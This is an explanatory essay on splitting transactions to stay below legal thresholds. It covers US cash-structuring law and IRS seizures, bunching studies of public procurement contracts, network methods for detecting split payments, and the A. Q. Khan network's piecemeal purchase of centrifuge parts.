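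A pattern of transactions has to be distinctive to prove intent. In 2016 the Second Circuit reversed seven structuring convictions against a man named Taylor, who argued that his transactions did not form a pattern that revealed his intent.

Bank staff can supply more direct evidence than the amounts alone, because they can show that a customer knew about the report before changing plans. A teller may remember that, on hearing about the report, a customer took back some of the cash or cancelled the transaction, as the Ratzlafs did.

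Several people may have to judge the same customer's purpose, and the law does not ask all of them to be equally sure.

| Decision | Who makes it | Standard for the customer's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Report the customer as suspicious | The bank | Knows, suspects or has reason to suspect |
| Seize the money | A judge, on an agent's sworn statement | Probable cause, as for an arrest warrant |
| Keep the money through a civil case | A court | More likely than not |
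| Convict the customer | A jury | Beyond reasonable doubt |

### When a bank must report its suspicions

Banks have a corresponding duty to report suspected splitting. Under the rule described in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which the main federal bank regulators also signed, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on transactions totalling at least $5,000 if it has reason to suspect that somebody designed them to evade a cash report. The transactions can fall on different days. Bank staff therefore have to judge the customer's intent as well as add up the amounts.

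According to the FFIEC examiners' manual, a bank should not assume that a customer is structuring just because they deposit $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank may need to look into the nature of the transactions, the account's history and what else it knows about the customer.

The customer might, for instance, own a shop whose insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. The owner would then go to the bank whenever the till approached that figure, and the deposits would look exactly like those of somebody avoiding a report. Peter Roskam, a congressman, gave a similar example at a 2015 hearing, published as the House Committee on Ways and Means' *Protecting Small Businesses from IRS Abuse* (2017). A restaurant owner who banks $8,000 on Friday and $2,000 on Monday to keep the till low is not structuring. If the owner does it because a teller said that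 smaller deposits avoid a form, Roskam said, it is a crime. (His figures are slightly off, since they add up to exactly $10,000 and a report is due only above that.)

The October 2025 guidance says that transactions at or near $10,000 do not require a suspicious activity report (SAR) unless the bank has some further reason to suspect evasion. It also says that banks need not record why they decided against filing, or separately review a customer after each SAR.

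These answers leave the law unchanged, and banks may still use automated systems to look for structuring. A cautious bank may therefore keep filing much as before, because an unnecessary SAR takes some staff time, while failing to file a necessary one could get the bank into trouble with a regulator. But the guidance makes it easier for a bank to wait for better evidence, which matters to customers because investigators have used these reports to decide whose money to seize.

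### Seizing the money

Under civil forfeiture, the government can take property involved in a crime without convicting or even charging anyone. In structuring cases, this power never depended on willfulness, so the government could still seize the bank accounts of people who did not know the law, even in the months when the Ratzlaf decision kept them out of prison.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined how IRS criminal investigators had used the power. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reviewed 301 randomly selected investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets mainly for structuring and through civil forfeiture. In 252 of the 278 cases where TIGTA could establish the nature of the funds (91%), it found no evidence that the money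 came from crime or that the owner had used it for any crime other than structuring. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. Owners in the other 231 lost $17.1 million.

The owners counted in the 91% figure may still have been guilty of structuring, because the offence covers honestly earned money. TIGTA obtained records of 229 interviews with owners. In 141 of them, the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below that amount. This is close to a confession, but an owner could know about the form and have another reason for making small deposits. In 39 interviews, the owners said outright that they wanted to keep their transactions from the government. One, like Ginsburg's imaginary trader, "wanted to avoid an audit".

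The figure also doesn't show that the owners had paid their taxes. TIGTA thought many of the patterns suggested tax avoidance, but in most of the 231 cases it found no sign that the IRS had looked for a tax crime.

TIGTA's findings about procedure are more damaging. Agents obtained most of their warrants based on transaction patterns. Of 235 warrant applications and similar documents, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, 40% included interviews with bank employees, and only six drew on an interview with the owner. In 29% of the documents, some of the owner's transactions exceeded $10,000, which suggests that those owners were not always trying to avoid a report.

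Agents usually spoke to owners after the seizure, often on the same day and before telling them about it. In 54 interviews the owner gave an explanation that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as an insurance limit or the need to buy stock. TIGTA could confirm in only 11 of these that agents had considered or checked the explanation.

Judges approved the warrants but seldom heard the owner's side afterwards. In the 252 cases where the money had no illegal source, only one owner took the dispute to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases in the sample, the government agreed not to prosecute as part of a settlement. Owners facing a possible prison sentence and large legal fees had good reason to settle even with a sound defence.

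The results were uneven. A car dealership denied structuring and said it routinely made deposits below $10,000, but it lost all of the roughly $262,000 that agents had seized. The same IRS field office had evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid an audit, but it returned $450,000 of the $500,000 it had seized from him.

### Two small businesses

Carole Hinders ran a Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, that did not take credit cards. In 2013 two IRS agents came to her home and told her they had seized her bank account, which held $32,820.56 (Finney, 2014, *Forfeiture Target Calls it 'a Violation of Civil Rights'*). Johnson (2016), a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which represented Hinders, says her mother had told her years earlier that deposits above $10,000 were a hassle for the bank. The government never charged her with a crime. She waited almost a year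 and a half for her money and had closed the restaurant by then.

Her case shows how fine the legal distinction can be. If she kept her deposits small to save the bank trouble, her guilt would depend on whether she knew that larger deposits would require the bank to file a report with the government.

A bank teller gave similar advice to Lyndon McLellan, who owned a convenience store in Fairmont, North Carolina. He kept most of his cash deposits to $10,000 or less because the teller said this meant less paperwork, according to CStore Decisions' *C-Store Owner Incorrectly Targeted by Drug Law Gets Money Back* (2015). In July 2014 the government seized his account, which held $107,702.66. A notice at the bank, like the one the Treasury had considered in 1988, might have warned both him and the teller.

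The government first offered McLellan half of his money. After the case attracted national attention, it agreed to return everything but tried to end the lawsuit in a way that would avoid paying his legal costs and interest, as the Institute for Justice's *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Convenience Store Owner* (2016) recounts. A judge refused to allow this.

The Institute for Justice chose these clients partly to change the law, so they are unlikely to be typical. TIGTA's random sample is better evidence of how common such seizures were.

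### The argument over the seizures

Richard Weber, then head of IRS Criminal Investigation, defended the seizures in his reply to the audit. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that he said his division had never broken the law and that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. His division also told the auditors that it often seized money before speaking to the owner so that the owner could not move it.

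Cronan argued that structuring does harm whatever the source of the money, because it deprives investigators of information. In his view, honest people are protected because the government must prove intent and a judge must find probable cause before any seizure.

There is also a practical reason for punishing people who structure clean money. Investigators use cash reports to find out whether money is dirty. If they had to prove it was dirty before acting against structuring, the offence would help them only when they already had evidence of another crime. NAAUSA, an association of federal prosecutors, made a similar objection to a bill that would have limited the offence to the proceeds of crime, saying the bill would effectively repeal the offence.

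That is a good argument for keeping the offence, but it does not justify seizing a restaurant's entire bank account on the evidence of its deposit slips. TIGTA concluded that the seizure programme had not followed the IRS's own stated aim of disrupting criminal enterprises.

Critics also point out that state and local agencies that worked on a case could ask for a share of what the owner forfeited. Owners forfeited $57.5 million in civil structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2015, and by September 2015 the Treasury had agreed to share $25.3 million of it with other agencies, nearly all of them state or local. The IRS commissioner, John Koskinen, told the House Committee on Ways and Means that the number of seizures was not a performance goal for his staff. That answers the charge that individual agents had targets, but the agencies still stood to gain from forfeitures.

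### Limits on seizures since 2014

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources in structuring cases unless the circumstances were exceptional. The Justice Department adopted its own limits in March 2015. If nobody has been charged, its prosecutors now generally need probable cause linking the money to another crime before they seize it. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015.

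The IRS also invited people who had forfeited money since late 2009 to ask for it back. *Written Testimony of John D, Fort* (Fort, 2018) reports that the IRS received 464 petitions. It could decide 208 of them itself, and it granted 174, returning $9.9 million. The other 256 concerned forfeitures that had gone through the courts, so the Justice Department decided them. The IRS recommended relief in 194 of these, but the department granted only 41, returning $1.9 million and keeping $22.2 million.

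The two agencies reached such different results partly because Justice Department rules presume that a forfeiture was valid. Under those rules, someone who structured money from a legal source is not an innocent owner and can only ask for leniency. Cronan said some of the unsuccessful petitioners had committed other crimes or kept structuring after the seizure. The department did not discuss individual cases or say how many petitioners fell into each group, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 215 had done nothing wrong apart from structuring.

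Congress wrote the IRS's 2014 policy into law in July 2019. Under section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act, quoted in Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, the IRS may seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or somebody structured the funds to conceal a crime other than structuring. Before the law passed, a later commissioner could have reversed the policy, as Koskinen had conceded.

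Structuring fell from more than 25% of IRS seizures in 2012 to 0.5% in 2019, according to the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*. The act restricts only the IRS and does not change the offence. A shopkeeper who splits legally earned takings to avoid a report still commits a crime, though the IRS can no longer seize her account for that alone.

### What a purpose test adds to counting

Deliberate splitting is an offence however slowly someone moves the cash, whereas an aggregation rule misses transactions that are spread out enough. Somebody who spreads $100,000 over a year and several banks to evade reports is as guilty as somebody who does it in a week. The offence also does not apply to shopkeepers with steady, honest takings, whom a longer aggregation window would catch.

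But a purpose test requires evidence of what a person intended, which is harder to get than the total of their transactions. A long, regular pattern may be convincing, but two or three deposits seldom are, so the offence is hardest to prove against somebody who splits a sum only once. The best evidence usually comes from what customers say and how they react when they learn about the report. Gathering it takes time, and questioning customers first gives guilty ones a chance to move the money.

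The 2019 act deals with this conflict by letting the IRS seize money before hearing from the owner, but requiring it to notify the owner within 30 days. The act also provides for a hearing on whether the IRS had probable cause, where a judge can hear the owner's explanation before the government keeps the money for good.

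## Finding split transactions in data

An auditor with thousands of records can look for signs of splitting before questioning anyone. If many people keep transactions small to avoid a threshold, amounts just below it will be unusually common, a pattern economists call bunching. Bunching can show that people are responding to a threshold, but not which of them broke a rule. To find individual cases, the auditor has to search the records for transactions that may be parts of a single larger one.

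### Measuring bunching

Suppose a country requires public bodies to hold an open tender for any contract worth more than €100,000. The table shows invented data for one year of contracts. The 95–100 row includes contracts for exactly €100,000.

| Value (thousands of euros) | Contracts signed | Contracts expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | 152 | 150 | +2 |
| 75–80 | 136 | 140 | −4 |
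| 80–85 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| 85–90 | 122 | 120 | +2 |
| 90–95 | 140 | 110 | +30 |
| 95–100 | 220 | 100 | +120 |
| 100–105 | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| 105–110 | 56 | 80 | −24 |
| 110–115 | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| 115–120 | 58 | 60 | −2 |

The expected numbers are estimates of how many contracts there would have been without the threshold. To get them, the analyst sets aside the four rows between 90 and 110, where the threshold may have changed people's behaviour, fits a line through the other six, and extends it across the gap. The line falls by 10 contracts a row.

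The two rows just below the threshold contain 360 contracts, when the line predicts 210. To compare this excess of 150 with results from other places, analysts divide it by the average number expected in a row. If *C* is the actual number in a row and *Ĉ* the expected number, the measure is:

*b* = sum of (*C* − *Ĉ*) ÷ average *Ĉ* = 150 ÷ 105 ≈ 1.43

Both the sum and the average cover only the rows just below the threshold. The excess here equals almost one and a half ordinary rows.

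Real distributions usually curve, so researchers fit a polynomial instead of a straight line. To see whether chance could explain the result, they reshuffle the errors of the fit many times and check how much *b* varies.

The rows above the threshold have 84 fewer contracts than expected. Officials may have trimmed some of these contracts to fit under €100,000, or moved a small part of the work into a separate contract. Either would take one contract from just above the threshold and add one just below it. That leaves 66 of the 150 extra contracts to explain. They could be the halves of 33 contracts worth nearly €200,000 each, or purchases that nobody would have made if they had required an open tender, but the histogram alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

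The estimate depends on the accuracy of the expected distribution. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2022) found that US federal contracts cluster at multiples of $5,000 and $10,000, so there might be a small spike at $100,000 even without a rule. A change in the legal threshold helps to solve this problem, because if the spike moves with the threshold, a preference for round numbers can't be the whole explanation.

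### Rules against dividing public contracts

The best bunching studies come from public procurement, because many governments publish the value of each contract and officials have good reasons to stay below the thresholds. In the United States, officials can use informal quotations for purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold. Above it, they usually have to write an evaluation plan, score proposals and negotiate with the best-rated bidders, and firms can file formal protests. The European Union's full procurement rules apply to public works contracts worth at least €5,404,000 in 2026 and 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU public contract thresholds 2026–2027* (2025).

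Both the US and the EU forbid splitting. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* prohibits agencies from dividing a purchase above the threshold into smaller ones to use the simplified procedures, so the purpose matters, as it does with structuring. The EU's 2014 procurement directive is stricter. Its article on *Methods for calculating the estimated value of procurement* prohibits subdividing a purchase "with the effect of" keeping it outside the directive, unless there are objective reasons, so an auditor doesn't have to prove what the official intended. The official might still have a defence if, for example, the town ordered new windows for a school and a storm damaged the school's roof months later.

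The same article requires a buyer to add up the values of all the contracts that a building project may lead to. If the total reaches the threshold, the directive applies to each contract. For regular purchases, such as a hospital's orders of gloves, the buyer generally adds up 12 months of orders. A public body must also count what its separate units buy, unless a unit is independently responsible for its purchasing.

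In a works project, the buyer can award small parts without the full procedures if each contract is worth less than €1 million and together they make up no more than 20% of the project's total value. For a €10 million building, that is up to €2 million of work. These rules may soon change, because in September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing its three main procurement directives with a single regulation, as the law firm Jones Day reported in *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026).

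### Extra contracts below the Czech thresholds

In July 2006 a Czech reform let officials choose which firms to invite to bid for a contract, provided they invited at least five. They could do this only if the contract's estimated value was below a new threshold, and they made the estimates themselves.

Palguta and Pertold (2017) found in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* that contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, especially in construction and services. An earlier draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion. They sorted these into bins 250,000 Czech crowns (about $12,500) wide and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial, leaving out the three bins just below the threshold.

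In the draft, *b* is 9.35 for construction, 3.03 for services and 2.00 for goods. It divides the excess in three bins by the expected height of one, which makes the construction excess look larger than it is. The three construction bins held 581 more contracts than the 186 or so the curve predicts, or roughly four times the normal number. The bins for services held about twice the normal number, and those for goods about two-thirds more than normal. Altogether, the extra contracts amounted to 11% of those officials awarded under the new procedure.

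The legal thresholds, rather than a common project size, seem to explain the bunching of Czech contracts. There was no significant bunching at these values in 2005, the year before the reform. The spike in construction contracts stayed at the legal threshold from 2007 to 2010, although inflation should have pushed it upwards if it had reflected the cost of a common type of project. When Palguta and Pertold compared contracts with the pattern before the reform instead of a smooth curve, the excess was smaller but still large. The number of contracts in the last bin below the threshold more than doubled in all three categories.

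In *Discretion and political favoritism* (2025), Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus studied two later changes to the Czech thresholds, in 2012 and 2016, and again found a concentration of construction contracts.

### Splitting or shrinking

An official can get below a threshold by buying less or recording a lower estimate, without splitting the purchase. A bunching study that counts these contracts as splits will overstate the amount of splitting.

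Carril examined this question in US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. The simplified acquisition threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011, and the spike in contracts moved with it after a delay, so 2011 had spikes at both values. Contracts for electronic equipment bunched heavily, but those for food hardly bunched at all. This is consistent with the rules, which let officials use the simplified procedures for ordinary commercial goods up to a far higher limit.

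To test whether splitting explained the bunching, Carril looked only at cases where an office had a single contract with a supplier in a year, since splitting a purchase with one supplier would produce several. The bunching was almost unchanged. It also persisted among products that an office had bought only once in the year, which would exclude offices that divided one product among several suppliers. A higher threshold should also make some splits unnecessary and so reduce the number of contracts. Carril compared offices that had bunched heavily before 2011 with offices that had not, and found that the heavy bunchers' number of contracts around the threshold increased after it rose.

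These tests make it unlikely that splitting explains most of the bunching, but there could still be a fair amount of splitting. An office could have divided a project among different suppliers under different product codes, for example by buying furniture from one firm and its installation from another. Each contract would pass both of Carril's filters. Functional splits like this are harder to spot in a list of contracts for the same reason that they are harder to add up.

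Carril concludes that officials mostly shrank purchases or gave them up. Carril measured how the number of contracts far from the threshold changed between 2006–2010 and 2012–2016, then used those changes to estimate what would have happened nearer the threshold if it had stayed at $100,000. The higher threshold led to about 4,100 more contracts and more than $500 million in extra spending a year. About two-thirds of the increase above $100,000 came from purchases that offices would otherwise not have made. Carril found almost no effect with the same method in periods when the threshold had not changed.

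Researchers can separate splitting from shrinking more directly in Colombia, because a public body's thresholds there depend on its annual budget. In 2019, the lower threshold was about $7,100 for bodies with the smallest budgets and about $11,400 for the next group. Two bodies with nearly the same budget could therefore have quite different thresholds, so researchers can use one body's purchases to estimate what the other's might have looked like without a threshold at that amount.

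*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) used these differences to study about 120,000 national government contracts from 2018 to March 2024. It found an excess just below the lower threshold equal to 60% of the comparison group's contracts, and a shortage of 57% just above it. The excess and shortage nearly balance, as they would if officials had mostly shrunk contracts from slightly above the threshold to slightly below it. At the higher threshold, where the most demanding kind of auction begins, the shortage was larger than the excess, at 48% compared with 27%. Officials may have abandoned some of the missing purchases and split others into parts too small to show up near the threshold.

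Ivars and Olave Cruz also searched for individual splits. Their rule flags contracts as parts of one purchase if the same body offered them within seven days and they have the same type, planned durations that differ by less than seven days, and values within 30% of each other. They call this method naive because it would miss purchases that an official divided unevenly or over a longer period.

The rule can also flag innocent purchases. Around the higher threshold, it found more apparent splits among bodies that did not face a threshold there than among those that did. Ivars and Olave Cruz suggest that the comparison bodies were splitting contracts to avoid their own thresholds, but many of the flagged contracts may have been ordinary repeat purchases. Their view that splitting is probably the main response at the higher threshold is therefore tentative.

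Ivars and Olave Cruz note that splitting is illegal in Colombia but shrinking is not, so a spike can contain both legal and illegal contracts.

### Whether lighter rules do harm

Some officials keep purchases below a threshold to help a friend's company, and others do it to get computers delivered before term starts. Both add to the spike in contracts just below the threshold, so researchers look at what happened to the contracts afterwards to tell the two motives apart.

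The Czech evidence points to some corruption. Until 2014, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificates, which made it easy for owners to hide. Palguta and Pertold found that after the 2006 reform, the chance that a construction contract just below the threshold went to one of these anonymous firms roughly tripled. The final price was also higher when anonymous firms won such contracts, by about 9% of the estimated value in construction and 6% in services, with no clear effect for goods. It is hard to see why an honest official would choose anonymous firms more often and also pay them more.

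But even after tripling, these firms' share of the contracts was only a few percent. The finding is good evidence that some officials used the new freedom badly, but it does little to explain why the others bunched. Contracts with traceable firms were also more expensive just below the threshold than well below it, which could reflect corruption, better quality or estimates that officials had set too low.

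Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a similar reform in Hungary that gave officials more discretion over contracts below a certain value. Szucs found that buyers manipulated contract values to avoid auctions, and that discretion raised prices and led officials to choose less productive firms.

In the United States, by contrast, contracts went better under the lighter rules. Carril found that when contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 became eligible for the simplified procedures in 2011, their cost overruns fell by an average of $2,800 (32%) and their delays by 5.7 days (7%). Officials also modified and terminated them less often. Carril argues that most federal officials want a good deal for their agency, so rules that limit their judgement do more harm than good. He estimates that such officials handle more than 82% of purchases and that the full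 procedures cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract. On those estimates, the best threshold would be $345,000.

These results can be reconciled. Carril measured how contracts performed after signing, while the Czech and Hungarian studies looked at prices and suppliers. A contract signed at an inflated price could still finish on time, with no overrun, and count as a success in Carril's data. Carril checked the performance measures against ratings of 390 government IT projects and found that better-rated projects performed better, but those ratings don't show whether the government paid too much.

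In Colombia, officials have to use an auction on both sides of the lower threshold, so staying below it saves them paperwork but doesn't let them choose the winner. Purchases still bunch heavily just below it, so bunching alone is weak evidence of favouritism. Ivars and Olave Cruz found no clear effect at this threshold on the number of bidders, how often the same firms won, or the gap between estimated and final prices. Their results for later changes to contracts varied with the statistical method, and they had not finished all their robustness checks.

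### From a pattern to a suspect

In the invented table, 360 contracts fall between €90,000 and €100,000, and about 210 of them would have been there anyway. If an auditor accused the officials responsible for all 360, more than half of the accusations would be false. The auditor can't identify the 150 extra contracts from their values alone, because a contract trimmed to €98,000 looks the same as one that was always going to cost €98,000. Even among the Czech construction contracts, where bunching was extreme, about a quarter of those just below the threshold would probably have been there anyway.

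Bunching is better for deciding where to look. An audit office could calculate *b* for each ministry and start with those with the highest values. It could then read their purchase files, which may show that a ministry ordered the two halves of a heating system a week apart.

A long run of one person's transactions just below a threshold is more informative, but the shopkeeper with the insurance limit would also produce one.

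Looking for bunching also misses splits that leave no spike. If €120,000 contracts are split into halves of €60,000, a few dozen of these halves will hardly be noticeable among the many contracts of that size. To catch these splits, an analyst has to match each half with the other.

### Searching a network of payments

The Colombian rule for flagging splits relies on finding contracts from the same buyer. Split payments are harder to find, because the parts of one sum may pass through accounts in different names. An analyst can instead treat the accounts as a network, with a point for each account and an arrow for each payment.

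Suppose a bank must report cash deposits above 1,000 crowns. Twelve customers each deposit 900 crowns in cash, and a few days later each transfers 880 to a man named Karel. No customer's deposits reach the threshold, and Karel has deposited no cash. But a network graph of the transfers shows that twelve accounts each sent Karel nearly all of the money deposited in them, for a total of 10,560 crowns.

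A simple search for such groups has four steps:

1. Choose a window, such as a month, and draw the network of payments within it.
2. Find accounts that quickly pass on most of what they receive.
3. Group those that share a source or a destination.
4. Add up the money that moved through each group and compare it with a threshold.

The last step is the usual aggregation test, except that nobody has to specify the linking key in advance, because it comes from the pattern of payments.

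Analysts can also train a program to recognise suspicious groups. One common type, a graph neural network, starts with a few numbers for each account, such as its age and average payment. It then repeatedly combines each account's numbers with those of the accounts it deals with, so an account's final score depends partly on its neighbours and their neighbours. Developers adjust the program until it gives high scores to accounts they know to be criminal and low scores to the rest.

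Innocent people's transactions can form the same patterns. Karel's twelve customers could be waiters who bank their tips and pay rent to the same landlord. An employer who pays 50 people looks like someone scattering money, and a parent collecting for a school trip looks like someone gathering it. Analysts can also search only the accounts they can see, which at a single bank are that bank's own.

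Researchers have trouble measuring how well these programs work. Banks can seldom publish their customers' payments, so researchers often test on synthetic data from a simulator that invents customers and plants criminal patterns among them. Every label is then correct, but the program is looking for patterns that the simulator's designers thought of, in a population that may be much tidier than a real one. In real records, the labels show whom investigators caught, so a splitter nobody noticed is counted as honest, and a program that flags that person appears to be wrong.

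### How many alerts are false

Even a program with low error rates can produce mostly false alerts when splitters are rare. Suppose a bank has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to splitters. Its program flags 90% of the splitters' accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Splitters | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 979,020 | 979,120 |
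| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 alerts, about 4%, are correct. The false alarms outnumber the splitters caught because 2% of a very large group is a larger number than 90% of a small one.

Accuracy is misleading here because the program classifies 98% of accounts correctly, while one that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9% correctly. The share of alerts that are correct is more useful, although it depends on how common splitters are in the data. If researchers tested the same program on 20,000 accounts that included 1,000 splitters, it would flag 900 splitters and 380 other customers, so 70% of its alerts would be correct even though the program had not improved. A bank therefore needs to know what share of the test accounts belonged to splitters before it can use such a result to estimate how many false alerts to expect.

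Whether 4% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If an employee spends half an hour on each one, the 20,880 alerts take 10,440 hours, or about a year's work for six people. A large bank might accept that workload to find 900 splitters. A flagged customer is also about 43 times as likely to be a splitter as a customer picked at random, so the alerts help staff decide where to look. Freezing every flagged account would be much harder to defend, since it would lock nearly 20,000 innocent customers out of their money.

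To make half of the alerts correct without missing more splitters, the bank would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%. Adding a second check might be easier. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 810 splitters and about 400 other customers would fail both checks, and two-thirds of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the two checks would likely make some of the same mistakes. For example, the waiters' landlord would probably fail a second check that also looked at the pattern of payments, but a phone call or a copy of the lease could clear him.

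## How the Khan network bought centrifuge plants in parts

A bank can find split deposits by adding up amounts and matching account numbers, but export officials can seldom do either when a buyer orders the parts of a machine from different firms. The best-documented case is the network of suppliers and middlemen that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built up from the mid-1970s. It bought the parts for a uranium enrichment plant in Pakistan and later set out to supply those for another to Libya. Manufacturers, licensing offices and customs officers in many countries could have stopped some of these orders, but they usually saw no reason to.

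### Pakistan's purchases in Europe

Khan learned where to buy centrifuge parts while working in the Netherlands. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the joint enrichment company of Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan had started buying from Urenco's suppliers that August, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters, electrical devices that can control centrifuge motors.

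Firms that had worked for Urenco could perhaps guess what Pakistan wanted, but they had no obligation to act on a guess. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, had agreed on a "trigger list" of goods that members would export only under international inspection. According to the National Security Archive (2011), a research institute that publishes declassified US documents, the list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use and left out dual-use goods such as inverters. A firm could therefore sell inverters to Pakistan without a licence, so no licensing officer would examine the order and customs officers would see only electrical equipment that was legal to export.

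Exporting countries were slow to add even centrifuges themselves to the lists. The Zangger Committee, another group of exporting countries with its own trigger list, added the centrifuge process in February 1984, according to *Zangger Committee*, a profile by the US nuclear security organisation NTI. Pakistan had first enriched uranium nearly six years earlier, in April 1978.

British customs officials discovered the programme that year by looking at several orders together and noticing a pattern of suspicious purchases, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). One order was for inverters from the British operations of Emerson Electric, an American firm. British officials concluded that Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases were for a plant to make weapons-grade uranium. In November 1978 they banned exports of inverters and told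 other governments that they had found a "potentially serious loophole". They had already stopped one sale through an intermediary, but were too late to stop an earlier shipment.

The Foreign Office worried that Pakistan would place a blocked order in another country. Nonpro Archive's *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a Foreign Office note in which officials wanted to prevent this, both to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and to protect the British manufacturer. They therefore listed other countries that might supply inverters. They expected Pakistan to need much longer to make inverters than to buy them. Officials were less optimistic in another paper from the same file, summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023). They recognised that Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters, and that delay might be the best they could achieve.

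Britain and the United States asked other supplier countries to help. A West German diplomat replied that his country had "more than adequate controls over exports", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology there. British diplomats suspected that Sweden would be reluctant to control more goods without more specific information. Such reluctance would have been understandable, because an inverter looks suspicious only to someone who knows what else the buyer has ordered, and much of that information was secret.

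### How Pakistan's orders changed

As governments learned which goods and buyers to watch, Khan's laboratory disguised some of its orders. The journalist Mark Hibbs reported in 2005 that it had hidden sensitive items in larger orders for things it did not need. An official Hibbs interviewed, quoted in *KRL Junk Orders* (Lewis 2005), said the first mixed shipments also gave the buyer a good record with customs. The laboratory then ordered only the items it wanted.

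Padding an order gives the checker misleading context, rather than removing context as splitting does. It also exploits a sensible habit, since customs officers with too many crates to open naturally trust a buyer whose earlier shipments were harmless.

Buyers can also try to avoid a control list by ordering the parts of a listed item. The supplier governments foresaw this. A note in a control list published by the South African government states that transfers of component parts should not defeat the controls, and that governments will "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts". Such a definition is hard to write because every component has components of its own, and the smaller ones tend to have more civilian uses. A buyer can order pump parts if the list stops at pumps, but a list that includes every pump part will also cover bolts that any hardware shop sells.

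Controls on finished goods can still help if the buyer is bad at making them. US officials wanted to force Pakistan to make its own because they thought it lacked engineers and managers. A buyer forced to do this needs tools, materials and training, and acquiring each one takes time and gives others another chance to notice the effort.

### Libya's order for 10,000 machines

Khan later turned his buying network into a business. His early sales did not always involve splitting orders, because he could take centrifuges from Pakistan's own stock and did not have to fool a manufacturer. In the mid-1990s Iran received parts for about 500 centrifuges that Pakistan had retired, and Libya's first 20 machines arrived already assembled.

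Libya then wanted far more centrifuges than Pakistan could spare. It received two sample machines of a more advanced type in September 2000, ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. Each machine had about 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN system, found that the network arranged manufacturing and shipping through firms and other entities abroad. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) names 13 countries.

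*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes about half a dozen main workshops. A factory in Malaysia made stationary parts, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African company made equipment for handling the uranium gas. The network also sold Libya a workshop of its own to make replacement parts and anything the other suppliers failed to deliver. No workshop needed to know what the others were doing, because Khan's middlemen kept track of the whole order.

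Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the governments of exporting countries treated membership as evidence that a country would control sensitive goods properly. Firms in both countries could therefore import such goods from other members with almost no checks on their final use. According to Albright and Hinderstein, neither country controlled the goods adequately. A Turkish workshop could import subcomponents from Europe, assemble them and send the result to Dubai, and the European licensing officer would have seen only a sale to a trusted country.

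Some suppliers understood more than others. The head of the South African company admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who allegedly worked on the same project, told the journalist Steve Coll that he realised after two years that the customers must be in the Middle East. In an extract reproduced in Perkovich's *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), Geiges says he feared losing his job and part of his pension if he went to the authorities, and looking foolish if the deal turned out to be legal. Geiges had an obvious interest in excusing himself, but splitting does make it easier for employees to stay quiet, because they can tell themselves that the parts they haven't seen might show the project is innocent.

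### What people could see at the Malaysian factory

The Malaysian factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE. It had about 30 permanent staff and made precision parts for cars and the oil industry. In 2001 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Khan's network, offered SCOPE an order that eventually covered 14 kinds of component. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million. (Laufer gives $13 million, probably by confusing the two currencies.)

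Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported that SCOPE's staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Tahir had sent them a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, who took back the drawings for each part once the staff had finished it and deleted drawings from the factory's computer. Tinner said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him.

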